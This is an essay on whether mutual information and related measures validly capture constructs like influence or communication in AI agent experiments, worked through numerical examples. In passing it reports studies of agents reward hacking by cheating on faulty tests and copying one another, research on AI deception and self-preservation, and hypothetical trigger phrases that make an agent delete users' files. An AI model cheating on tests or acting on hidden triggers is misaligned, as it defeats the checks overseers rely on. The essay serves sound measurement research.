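# Construct validity of information-theoretic measures of AI agent behavior

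## What it means for a measure of behavior to be valid

Information theory began in Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) as a mathematics of telegraph and telephone lines. Its quantities describe how strongly variables depend on one another, whatever the variables are. That generality appeals to researchers who study AI agents, which are programs that take a series of actions toward a goal and now mostly run on large language models. A researcher logs an agent's observations, incoming messages and actions, computes a number in bits from them, and reports it as "communication", "influence", "coordination" or "knowledge".

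A researcher can calculate a measure correctly and still misinterpret it. For example, two agents that react to the same clock will show a statistical dependence even if they never exchange a message. A researcher who calls that dependence communication is wrong, and repeating the calculation won't reveal the mistake. Psychologists encountered this problem with personality tests and developed terms for it. A construct is the property a researcher wants to measure, such as communication, rather than the number used to measure it. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and argument support interpreting the number as a measure of the construct.

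### Where the idea comes from

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association had to decide what research a psychological test needs before publication. Some tests can be checked against a clear criterion. For example, an employer can compare scores on a block-handling test with later job performance. A test of anxiety has no such criterion, and a psychiatrist's rating of the same person is only another imperfect sample of the trait. Two committee members, Cronbach and Meehl, addressed this problem in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Researchers who study agents nearly always face the same problem, since nobody has a trusted measurement of an agent's "coordination" to compare a new measure against.

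Their worked example is a test X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The correlation itself needs no defense, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety does, because X might equally measure academic ambition. Other correlations help decide between these readings. X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, which fits the anxiety reading. Its correlations with social class and vocational aim are negligible, which makes the ambition reading hard to defend.

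Whether a measure is valid depends on how the construct is defined. For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observations. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid may convince the first that it has failed. The same thing happens with "influence" between agents. One researcher means that a message changed what the receiver did, and another means that the message predicts what the receiver did. The same number can support the second, weaker claim without supporting the first.

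They listed several kinds of evidence beyond correlations: differences between groups that ought to differ, changes in the score under experimental intervention, observation of how people arrive at their answers, and mathematical analysis of the scoring rule. Mathematical analysis deserves more attention than it usually gets. Psychologists had measured "empathy" by how well a judge predicted another person's questionnaire answers. A mathematical analysis then showed that the scores depend on several attributes of the judge that affect how he perceives anyone, so they were not evidence of sensitivity to a particular person. Because information-theoretic formulas are short, the same kind of analysis can show, before anyone runs an agent, which features of an experiment will change the score.

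Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gave the correlational evidence for construct validity its standard form. Convergent evidence is agreement between independent methods of measuring the same construct, and discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement with measures of things the construct is supposed to differ from. They reanalyzed a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another and also took a word-association test. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with peer ratings of honesty but only .13 with the word-association measure of courtesy, so most of what the ratings had in common came from the method of rating.

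Two information-theoretic scores computed from the same log of agent runs use almost the same method, down to the counts that go into them. Their agreement is therefore closer to what Campbell and Fiske called reliability, which is agreement between maximally similar methods. Convergent evidence for a measure of communication would have to come from a different method, such as an experiment that blocks the messages and checks whether the receiver's behavior changes.

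Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A test that supports one inference may fail to support another, so evidence for one use of a formula does not validate it for every use. They also doubted that a single coefficient could usually express construct validity. Validating mutual information therefore means checking whether evidence supports a given inference from it in a given experiment.

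### How AI evaluation stands

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the best survey of current practice. It covers benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score language models. The survey narrowed 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then recorded how each paper defined the phenomenon it meant to measure, chose its tasks, scored them and used the scores to support its claims.

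Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about four benchmarks in ten had a stated and widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Test items came solely from easily available datasets in 12.3% of cases, and partly from them in another 27.0%. These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest, though the overall pattern would hold even if many of the papers were coded differently. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, agreement was moderate (a mean kappa of .524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

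Four of the eight recommendations from Bean and colleagues apply to information-theoretic measures with little change: define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, use statistics to compare results, and justify the step from score to claim. They illustrate the second with GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems that its creators offered as a probe of informal reasoning. Solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a low score could reflect weakness in either. A high score could partly reflect memorization, since models do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data.

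Pooling many benchmarks does not remove the difficulty. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examines factor models, a technique from intelligence research that is meant to establish validity by finding a few underlying abilities behind many test scores. When applied to language models, the technique tends to produce an "ability" that is largely a proxy for model size. This is a failure of discriminant validity in Campbell and Fiske's sense.

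Research on agents also has validity problems. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. By their criteria, no study supported more than a weak judgment that a property was present. Most of the evidence pointed toward the properties, but it was not valid enough to support a stronger judgment. They found that the positive studies of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, could not separate self-knowledge from memorized text. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes a similar problem in the scoring of agents' work. Researchers have treated automatic scores, a judging model's verdicts and checks of the action log as interchangeable measures of "success", although handling the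 task, respecting the policy and making the right decision to commit are separate attributes.

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a background concept (the loose everyday idea), a systematized concept (an explicit definition), an instrument, and the measurements the instrument produces. It argues, plausibly, that machine-learning researchers tend to skip the explicit definition and go straight from the loose idea to the instrument. Information theory makes this unusually easy because its instruments already have everyday names.

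### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all values and the base-2 logarithm gives the answer in bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.) A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that always lands heads has 0, and a coin that lands heads one time in ten has 0.469.

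Shannon showed that his entropy formula follows, up to the choice of unit, from three requirements. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities. It should increase with the number of options when all are equally likely. If one choice is split into two successive choices, the total should stay the same once the later choice is weighted by how often it arises. Shannon relied little on this derivation. He wrote that the real justification for the definitions would lie in their implications, and the most important of these are theorems about how much information a noisy channel can carry.

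Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. To compute it, take the entropy of Y separately for each value of X and average the results, weighting each by how often that value occurs. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The two forms are always equal, so knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y by exactly as much as knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The quantity is zero only if X and Y are independent.

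Shannon called mutual information the rate of transmission and explained the need for it with a line that sends 1,000 random binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. The line transmits 919 bits a second, not 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. If noise makes the output independent of the input, mutual information is zero, but half the digits still match by chance. Counting matches would then give a rate of 500 bits a second, even though flipping a coin at the receiving end would match just as many digits. In psychologists' terms, the count of matches fails a discriminant test that mutual information passes, which is a strong reason to use mutual information.

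Shannon's information theory excludes meaning by design. He wrote on the first page of "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" that messages often have meaning, but that these semantic aspects "are irrelevant to the engineering problem", for which it matters only that the message is one selected from a set. A true report and a false one have the same information content if they are equally probable. Anyone who interprets a measurement in bits as "the agent told its partner where the target was" is adding meaning that the theory doesn't provide.

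Other fields borrowed the vocabulary of information theory within a few years, and in 1955 the chairman of the radio engineers' group on information theory asked in an editorial whether the group should extend its interests to management, biology and psychology. Shannon replied in 1956 with a one-page note called "The Bandwagon", which is quoted at length in *TMI*, a chapter of the biography *A Mind at Play*. He expected many of the concepts to prove useful in other fields and thought some results were already promising. But he warned that establishing such an application was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain" and required the slow work of hypothesis and experiment, much as Cronbach and Meehl had asked of anyone who names a test.

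### An agent that acts in 10% of runs, or 30%

Suppose an agent does something, say asks a person for confirmation, in 10% of runs under condition A and in 30% under condition B, where the conditions are two versions of its instructions. Each percentage is a behavioral rate, the share of runs in which the agent does a given thing under a given condition. With equal numbers of runs, the probabilities are these:

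| | Acts | Does not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Condition B | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Across all runs the agent acts 20% of the time, which gives an output entropy of 0.722 bits. The entropy is 0.469 bits within condition A and 0.881 within condition B, for an average of 0.675. The mutual information between condition and action is 0.722 − 0.675 = 0.047 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so seeing whether the agent acted also reduces uncertainty about the condition by 0.047 bits on average, from 1 bit to 0.953.

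A researcher might write that the instructions have little influence on the agent, or that the agent's behavior shows it knows which instructions it received. Either statement can be wrong because the researcher measured an unsuitable quantity, estimated it inaccurately, or claimed more than the result supports.

The quantity is a property of a probability distribution that the agent only partly determines. The rates of 10% and 30% describe the agent, but the experimenter chose to split the runs evenly between conditions. If nine runs in ten used condition A, the same agent would yield 0.019 bits. Reporting "0.047 bits" as a property of the agent is therefore mistaken, even with unlimited data, unless the researcher defines that property as assuming an even split.

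Nobody observes the true rates, so the estimate is calculated from counts. With ten runs per condition, the counts will match the true rates exactly, with one action under A and three under B, in only about one experiment in ten. If the agent acts twice under each condition, the formula returns 0. If it never acts under A and acts four times under B, the formula returns 0.236 bits, five times the true value. Mutual information cannot be negative, and estimates of it from few runs are too high on average.

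The claim can fail even when the distribution is explicit and there are thousands of runs. In that case, 0.047 bits shows that condition and action are dependent and, if the researcher assigned the conditions at random, that changing the instructions makes a difference. The formula does not provide a standard for judging whether that difference is "little". The rate has tripled, which would matter a great deal if the action were dangerous. Yet someone guessing whether the agent acted in each run would do best to guess "no" under both conditions, and would be right 80% of the time whether or not they knew the condition.

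Calling this "knowledge" is even less justified. Version B may be longer, and longer instructions may make this agent more likely to ask for confirmation whatever they contain. More runs would make the 0.047 estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show whether length or content caused the gap. To find out, the researcher has to test one pair of instructions with the same content but different lengths, and another with the same length but different content, and see which pair reproduces the gap.

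## What mutual information computed from behavioral rates depends on

Even if a researcher knows every behavioral rate exactly, the mutual information between condition and action depends on more than the agent. It also changes with the mix of test conditions, the categories used to code behavior, and how common the behavior is.

### The mix of test conditions

In the 10%/30% example, putting 5% of the runs in condition B instead of half cuts the mutual information from 0.047 to 0.010 bits, though the agent stays the same. The reason is easiest to see when mutual information is written as an average over conditions:

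I(X;Y) = Σ p(x) D(x), where D(x) = Σ p(y|x) log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y)]

D(x) measures how far behavior under condition x departs from behavior across all runs. The mix of conditions sets both the weights p(x) and the overall rates p(y). With an even split, the agent acts in 20% of all runs, and D is 0.053 bits for A and 0.041 for B. With 5% of runs in B, the overall rate falls to 11%. D for B rises to 0.192 bits, but B has only 5% of the weight. Condition A, which has the other 95%, is now so close to the overall rate that its D falls to 0.0008 bits.

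Schamberg, Chapman and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, give an extreme case. Winning the lottery changes a person's spending a great deal, so the difference in average spending between winners and everyone else is large, however rare winners are. But mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, and the entropy of "won the lottery" is close to zero, so the mutual information between winning and spending is negligible. They distinguish the effect of winning on a winner's spending from the effect of the lottery on spending in general. A researcher who wants to know whether a rare trigger phrase makes an agent misbehave is interested in the first kind of effect, but mutual information at realistic frequencies measures the second.

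No mix of conditions is neutral. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, used information theory to measure how specific a biological cause is to its effect, and showed that this measure is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. Even equal weights depend on how the researcher lists the conditions. If the list has nine paraphrases of A and one version of B, equal weighting puts nine runs in ten in condition A.

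A researcher who prefers equal weights also has to use them for both the output entropy and the average conditional entropy. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), a study of training as a form of compression, weights inputs by frequency, then repeats the analysis with equal weights and notes that the second quantity is not true mutual information. Mixing the two weightings can give a negative result, which is impossible for mutual information. In the agent example, with 5% of runs in B, the output entropy is 0.500 bits, and subtracting the unweighted average of the two conditional entropies, 0.675 bits, leaves −0.175 bits.

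Published measures of language models have the same dependence. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined a model's "susceptibility" on a question as the mutual information between its answer and the context placed before the question. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) explains that, in theory, the average covers all possible contexts. Du and colleagues instead built 600 short statements for each of 122 topics, and any one person or place appeared in only six of them. Statements that mentioned the subject of the question usually shifted the answers more than others did, so a set with more relevant statements would probably have given the same models higher susceptibility scores. The scores varied little across three random samples of contexts, which is good evidence of reliability, but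 all three samples followed the same procedure, so this does not show what scores a different procedure would give.

Sometimes the agents' own behavior changes how often each condition occurs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes networks of 256 agents working on programming problems with a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. At those rates, the mutual information between having a cheating neighbor and cheating would be 0.212 bits if half the agents had a cheating neighbor, and 0.063 bits if one in twenty did. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, which exposed more of their neighbors to cheating.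 Mutual information could therefore rise from round to round, and look like growing influence, even if every agent kept responding to its neighbors in the same way.

### How the researcher codes behavior

In the 10%/30% example, "does not act" could include both carrying on without confirmation and abandoning the task. Suppose the runs are split evenly and the full rates are those in the first row below.

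| Categories | Condition A | Condition B | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks / carries on / abandons | 10% / 60% / 30% | 30% / 60% / 10% | 0.075 bits |
| Asks / anything else | 10% / 90% | 30% / 70% | 0.047 bits |
| Carries on / anything else | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% | 0 bits |

The whole effect disappears under the last coding, because the instructions only move runs between asking and abandoning, which that coding merges. Merging categories can never raise mutual information, since the merged record contains only information that was already in the finer one. It leaves mutual information unchanged only if the merged categories occur in the same proportion to each other under every condition.

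Reducing results to two categories can lose much of the information they carry. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) describes an exercise test for heart disease with six categories of result. Reducing them to "positive" and "negative" loses about a third of the information about the disease over most of the range of disease frequency. In a second example, splitting continuous test results at the best single cutoff lowers mutual information from 0.106 to 0.071 bits.

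Finer coding can also pick up differences unrelated to the construct. Suppose the agent asks "May I proceed?" under A and "Shall I proceed?" under B because it copies a verb from its instructions. Coding the two phrasings separately raises the value from 0.047 to 0.209 bits. The additional 0.162 bits reflect a real dependence, but if the construct is caution, they are irrelevant. Almost any change to an agent's instructions will affect its wording somewhat, so a fine enough coding of its text could bring the value close to 1 bit, the entropy of the condition. The categories therefore have to come from the definition of the construct.

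### How common the behavior is

Mutual information cannot exceed the output entropy, because knowing the condition cannot remove more uncertainty about behavior than there was. Suppose an agent deletes a user's files in 0% of runs under condition A and 2% under condition B, with half the runs under each. It deletes files in 1% of all runs, so the output entropy is 0.081 bits. The mutual information is 0.010 bits. It is also 0.010 bits for an agent that opens with a greeting in 44% of runs under A and 56% under B.

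Mutual information is still sensitive to rare behavior. A rise from 0% to 2% gives 0.010 bits, about 35 times the 0.0003 bits given by a rise from 49% to 51%. The 0.010 bits is small because the agent's behavior hardly varies.

Large effects can also give small values of mutual information. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024) uses data from a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, in which 2 of 199 vaccinated patients and 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients died. The death rate was about twelve times as high among the unvaccinated, yet the mutual information is 0.043 bits, slightly less than in the 10%/30% example. The phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, is also low, at 0.23. Yule's Q, which rescales the odds ratio to run from −1 to 1, is 0.86. Pohle and colleagues argue that phi understates dependence because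 it can reach 1 only when the two events always occur together, which is impossible if one is much rarer than the other. Mutual information has a similar limitation, since it reaches 1 bit in a two-by-two table only if both variables split evenly and each determines the other.

The limit also affects comparisons between questions. Du and colleagues note that answers to yes–no questions tend to have much lower entropy than answers to open ones. A lower susceptibility score on a yes–no question therefore need not mean that the model holds its view more firmly. (Dividing by the output entropy is a common remedy, with problems of its own.)

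### What the number leaves out

Mutual information does not show which condition has the higher rate. An agent that acts in 30% of runs under A and 10% under B gives 0.047 bits, the same as the original agent, whose rates are reversed. If B adds a safety warning and the action is harmful, the warning makes this agent act less often and the original agent more often. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, against 4 of 68 without that sentence. In another, a warning from an honest agent cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. If these shares were the true rates and each condition had equal weight, the two effects would give similar values, 0.155 bits for the sentence that increased cheating and 0.140 bits for the warning that reduced it.

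A measure's lack of direction matters most when its name implies one. Du and colleagues also gave each context a "persuasion score" equal to D(x), which measures how far the context shifts the distribution of answers. A context can score highly by shifting the model toward an answer that is neither the model's original answer nor the one the context states. They checked whether contexts that switched the model to their stated answer scored higher than contexts that left its answer unchanged. The difference was significant for 59% of open questions and only 34% of yes–no questions. The score is better described as a measure of how much the answers change than of persuasion.

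Mutual information doesn't identify causes. The same table of rates can arise because X affects Y, Y affects X, or something else affects both. In Vaid's networks, an agent with a cheating neighbor may have copied that neighbor, or the neighbor may have copied the agent in an earlier round. Vaid's experiments provide stronger evidence of causation. They showed agents the same cheat and changed only the record's description of it. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Because the experiments changed the record directly, their causal conclusion would hold whichever measure of association Vaid had reported.

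The formula also has no term for how much an outcome matters. Benish points out that learning that a patient with an even chance of survival has died provides 1 bit, the same as learning the result of a coin toss. Doctors have used mutual information despite this. *Fifty years of Shannon information theory*, a review of its use in diagnosis, reports that Good and Card proposed it in 1971 as a "quasi-utility", a substitute for real costs and benefits when those are hard to estimate. That is reasonable for comparing tests for the same disease, but it doesn't justify treating file deletion and greetings as equally important, because file deletion is obviously worse.

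### Rate differences and odds ratios

*Selecting the right objective measure for association analysis*, a data mining comparison, warns that measures of association can conflict and recommends choosing one by the properties an application needs. For a yes-or-no behavior under two conditions, A and B, the main alternatives to mutual information are the rate difference and the odds ratio. The rate difference is the rate under B minus the rate under A. The odds ratio is the odds of acting under B divided by the odds under A. For rates of 10% under A and 30% under B, the odds ratio is (0.3/0.7) / (0.1/0.9), or about 3.9.

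| Rates under A and B | Runs in B | Mutual information | Rate difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 50% | 0.047 bits | +20 points | 3.9 |
| 10% and 30% | 5% | 0.010 bits | +20 points | 3.9 |
| 30% and 10% | 50% | 0.047 bits | −20 points | 0.26 |
| 0% and 2% | 50% | 0.010 bits | +2 points | infinite |
| 44% and 56% | 50% | 0.010 bits | +12 points | 1.6 |

Neither alternative depends on the mix of conditions, and both show the direction of the effect. The rate difference is usually the best choice when a decision depends on the result, because it converts directly into consequences. A difference of 2 percentage points means 20 more deletions per thousand runs. Schamberg and colleagues similarly point out that the fall in cancer risk from quitting smoking may be more useful than a number of bits.

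The odds ratio has a further advantage when a researcher selects runs by their outcome, for instance by keeping every run with an incident and one in a hundred of the others. This selection distorts the rate difference but leaves the odds ratio unchanged. *Comparing measures of association in 2x2 probability tables* (Hasenclever and Scholz, 2013) gives the general result that multiplying a row or column of the table by a constant does not affect the odds ratio. Mutual information, by contrast, depends on the row and column totals. At any fixed odds ratio other than 1, it is highest for the symmetric table and falls toward zero as the totals become lopsided.

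Hasenclever and Scholz do not consider that fall a defect. They were searching large numbers of genetic tables for strong associations, and they call tables with a nearly empty row or column "junk tables" because in practice it is hard to tell whether the dependence in them is strong. Giving such tables less weight makes sense in that search. In a safety test, however, the nearly empty column may be the one that contains the deletions, and then the same weighting works against the purpose of the test.

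Odds ratios have their own weaknesses. The odds ratio is infinite for a rise from 0% to 2% and also for a rise from 0% to 90%. A rise from 0.1% to about 0.38% has the same odds ratio as the rise from 10% to 30%, though it adds about 3 events per thousand runs instead of 200. Readers also tend to mistake odds ratios for ratios of rates. In one of Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, against 4% of those that saw only honest work. The odds ratio is 376, though the first rate is 23.5 times the second.

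Mutual information is most useful when there are more than two conditions or outcomes, or when the form of the dependence is unknown. Suppose an agent asks for confirmation in 10% of runs with no warning, 30% with a mild warning and 10% with a severe one. If the three conditions are weighted equally, the correlation between severity and asking is zero, and comparing only the two extremes also shows no difference, but mutual information is 0.044 bits. Mutual information can also detect a condition that changes how variable an agent's spending is without changing the average.

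Mutual information does not depend on how the researcher labels or orders the categories, so it suits variables with no natural order, such as the choice of a tool. It also puts different kinds of variables on the same scale. A researcher can ask whether an agent's choice among five tools depends more on the user's language or on the length of the request, which would take many separate comparisons using rate differences. The answer holds only for the mix of languages and lengths in the test. Researchers should report the rates and the mix alongside the mutual information, because a reader can calculate all three measures from them but cannot recover the rates from the mutual information.

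## Uncertainty coefficients and other normalized measures

Since mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the behavior, researchers often divide by that entropy. The result is the uncertainty coefficient:

U(Y|X) = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

If X is the condition and Y the behavior, this is the share of the uncertainty about behavior that disappears, on average, when one learns the condition. It is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if the condition fixes the behavior. Dividing by H(X) gives the reverse coefficient, U(X|Y), which is the share of the uncertainty about the condition that disappears when one sees the behavior. Statisticians also call the coefficient Theil's U, after the econometrician Henri Theil, who proposed informational measures of explanatory power in a 1970 article on outcomes such as "yes" or "no". (Forecasters use the same name for an unrelated measure of forecast error.)

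Normalizing can reveal a strong dependence even when the behavior is rare. Suppose an agent deletes files whenever a trigger phrase appears, and never otherwise, and the phrase appears in 1% of runs. The mutual information is only 0.081 bits because deletions are rare, but U(behavior|condition) is 1, which correctly shows that the phrase determines the behavior. However, sharing a 0-to-1 scale doesn't make values of U fully comparable across agents and tasks, because each value is a fraction of a different total, the entropy of that agent's behavior. Normalizing can therefore change which agent appears more affected.

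### How normalizing reverses a ranking

The table compares three agents, each with equal numbers of runs under two conditions. The first asks for confirmation in 10% of runs under one condition and 30% under the other. The second deletes files in 0% of runs under one condition and 2% under the other, and the third deletes files even less often.

| Rates under A and B | Mutual information | U(behavior\|condition) | U(condition\|behavior) |
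|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 0.047 bits | 0.065 | 0.047 |
| 0% and 2% | 0.010 bits | 0.125 | 0.010 |
| 0% and 0.02% | 0.0001 bits | 0.068 | 0.0001 |

The condition matters about twice as much for the second agent as for the first when measured by U(behavior|condition), but less than a quarter as much when measured by U(condition|behavior). Even the third agent, which deletes files in two of every 10,000 runs under condition B, scores slightly higher than the first on U(behavior|condition).

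Both coefficients are correct, but they suit different purposes. U(behavior|condition) suits predicting what the agent will do when the condition is known, while U(condition|behavior) suits inferring the condition from what the agent did. An auditor trying to tell from an agent's actions whether it received a hidden instruction needs the second. The auditor can infer little from the deletion agent's actions, since 98% of its runs under B look just like its runs under A.

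Neither coefficient measures the share of correct predictions. For all three agents, the best guess about behavior is "no" under both conditions, so knowing the condition doesn't make that guess more accurate. Even after normalizing, both coefficients depend on how runs are split between the conditions. For the 10%/30% agent, reducing condition B's share of runs from 50% to 5% cuts U(behavior|condition) from 0.065 to 0.021 and U(condition|behavior) from 0.047 to 0.036.

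Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, describe a similar reversal in the scoring of algorithms that sort items into groups. The usual score divides mutual information by the average of the entropies of the algorithm's grouping and the correct grouping. In their example, one algorithm's grouping has more mutual information with the correct grouping, but another's scores higher because its entropy is lower. They recommend dividing by the entropy of the correct grouping alone, which is the same for every algorithm and so cannot change the ranking.

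When agents are tested under the same mix of conditions, the entropy of the condition is fixed, so that advice would favor U(condition|behavior). The advice is less convincing for agents than for grouping algorithms, because a researcher may have a good reason to take an agent's own variability into account, as in the trigger-phrase example. In that case the researcher should also report the entropy of the behavior, so readers can see whether a high share comes from a strong dependence or a small total.

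### Nearly deterministic agents and sparse categories

If an agent always does the same thing, H(Y) is zero and U(behavior|condition) is zero divided by zero. Conventions for this case vary. *The natural stability of autonomous morphology* (2024) sets the coefficient to zero. It simulates the evolution of word endings, in which a grammatical slot starts with five possible endings and eventually has only one, so the entropy always falls to zero. Under this convention, the coefficient in the trigger-phrase example stays at 1 however rare the phrase becomes, then drops to 0 when the phrase no longer appears. Leaving the value undefined is better for agents, because a sample without the phrase provides no evidence about its effect.

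Estimates of the coefficient become unreliable well before the entropy reaches zero. Suppose an agent deletes files in 1% of runs under both conditions, so the true coefficient is 0, and a researcher makes 50 runs per condition. The chance of exactly one deletion is about 37%. Whichever condition it falls under, the estimate of U(behavior|condition) is then 0.125, which is the true value for an agent with rates of 0% and 2%. There is also a 37% chance of no deletions, which leaves the coefficient undefined. After one deletion, the estimated mutual information is 0.010 bits, which few readers would find impressive, but they might take a one-eighth reduction in uncertainty for a real effect.

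Having many categories and few runs causes a different kind of inflation. Suppose there are ten runs under each of two conditions, and every distinct transcript is its own category. If no two transcripts are identical, each transcript identifies its condition, so the estimated U(condition|behavior) is 1 even if the agent ignored its instructions. The estimated U(behavior|condition) is 0.23, because it divides the same 1 bit of estimated mutual information by the transcripts' estimated entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. Jerdee and colleagues use the same extreme case, an algorithm that puts every item in its own group, to show that uninformative output can get the maximum score.

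Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, developed a correction for chance. Their adjusted mutual information is

(I − E[I]) / (M − E[I])

where E[I] is the average mutual information after randomly reassigning the labels while keeping the size of each category, and M is an upper limit, such as the larger of the two entropies. The adjusted score is 0 when the data show no more dependence than shuffled data do on average, and 1 when the mutual information reaches the limit. In the transcript example, every shuffle also gives 1 bit, so the adjusted score is 0. It is 0 for the single deletion too, since every shuffle puts that deletion under one condition or the other.

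An adjusted score from a small sample can be far from the true coefficient. For example, an agent might take an action in one of ten runs under condition A and three of ten under B, matching the true rates of 10% and 30%. Shuffling the data gives 0.044 bits of mutual information on average, almost as much as the observed 0.047. With the behavior's entropy as the upper limit, the adjusted score is 0.005, although the true U(behavior|condition) is 0.065. With 1,000 runs per condition at the same rates, the adjusted score is 0.064. The low score from 20 runs reflects weak evidence and does not show that the effect is weak.

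Jerdee and colleagues object that most random reassignments spread items evenly across the table, unlike the groupings researchers compare in practice. Their alternative, reduced mutual information, subtracts the information needed to describe the table itself. When they tested algorithms on artificial networks with known groups, the two corrections gave similar results, but the uncorrected score often favored an algorithm that found far too many groups. Dividing the uncorrected score by the entropy of the known groups alone made this worse, because the usual denominator at least lowers the score for extra groups. Researchers who use U(condition|behavior) with many behavior categories therefore especially need a correction for chance.

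### An uncertainty coefficient for dialogue

Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, apply a version of the coefficient to conversations with language models. They use I(A;S′|S) / H(S′|S) to measure how much a message A reduces uncertainty about the reply S′, given the message S that A answered. The numerator is conditional mutual information, which is the mutual information between A and S′ computed separately for each value of S, then averaged. To get categories, they sort the messages in each conversation into two to four clusters of similar meaning.

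The paper treats the ratio as undefined when the entropy in the denominator is zero, and as unmeasurable when it is 0.05 bits or less. It corrects the entropy estimates for sample size, then compares each result with the values from 2,000 shuffles of A among turns with the same S. A result counts only if it exceeds 95% of the shuffled values, and the paper labels any other result "inconclusive" rather than low. These precautions are necessary because the corrected ratio still averaged 0.07 in simulations of short conversations with no true dependence.

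In 58 conversations between one of the researchers and various assistants, the ratio passed this test for 36 of the human's records and 25 of the models'. Both sides passed in 24 conversations, and the human's messages had the higher ratio in 20 of these. Across the 24, the human's ratio was higher by a median of 0.055. This gap could mean that the human influenced the model more than the reverse. It could also arise because the human's messages were more varied, since the two ratios have different denominators, one for the model's replies and one for the human's. Comparing the numerators and denominators separately would distinguish between these explanations.

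A further test replaced each message with one from another turn and left the surrounding messages unchanged. The ratio fell by 87–92%, which is good evidence that it depends on how messages and replies are paired. This is weaker evidence that messages influence replies, since the two may match only because they belong to the same stage of a task. The paper says the measure is not causal but also describes it as how much a prompt "shapes" the response. "Conditional predictability of replies" would be a safer name.

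### Bi-predictability and agency

Some of the same researchers have proposed a normalized measure with a much larger claim attached. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, define "bi-predictability" as

P = I(S,A;S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

where S is what an agent observes, A is its action and S′ is the outcome. They don't present P as a score for intelligence, which in their account also requires learning, monitoring P and adapting. They interpret P as the agent's "grip" on its environment, and argue that it cannot exceed one half in any classical (non-quantum) system and must be lower once a system has agency.

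P cannot exceed 1/2. Its numerator is at most H(S′), and also at most H(S,A), the joint entropy of observation and action, which is at most H(S) + H(A). Adding these two limits shows that twice the numerator is at most H(S) + H(A) + H(S′), the denominator of P. P equals 1/2 only when the observation and action are independent, together determine the outcome, and can both be recovered from it.

An actor that flips a fair coin meets all these requirements if it observes nothing and the coin determines the outcome. The numerator is 1 bit and the denominator is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 bits, so P is 1/2. This is the maximum value, which agency is supposed to prevent P from reaching, even though the actor selects actions that affect the world.

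The coin-flipper is not an agent as Hafez and colleagues define one. They require three things for agency: choice, H(A|S) > 0; effect, I(A;S′|S) > 0; and asymmetry, a nonzero difference ΔH = H(S′|S,A) − H(S,A|S′). The coin-flipper has choice and effect but no asymmetry. *The Informational Cost of Agency*, a companion paper by Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), also narrows the claim, so that P must fall below 1/2 only for "responsive" agents, whose actions depend on their observations. The narrower claim is correct, because any dependence between S and A makes H(S,A) smaller than H(S) + H(A), which lowers the limit on P.

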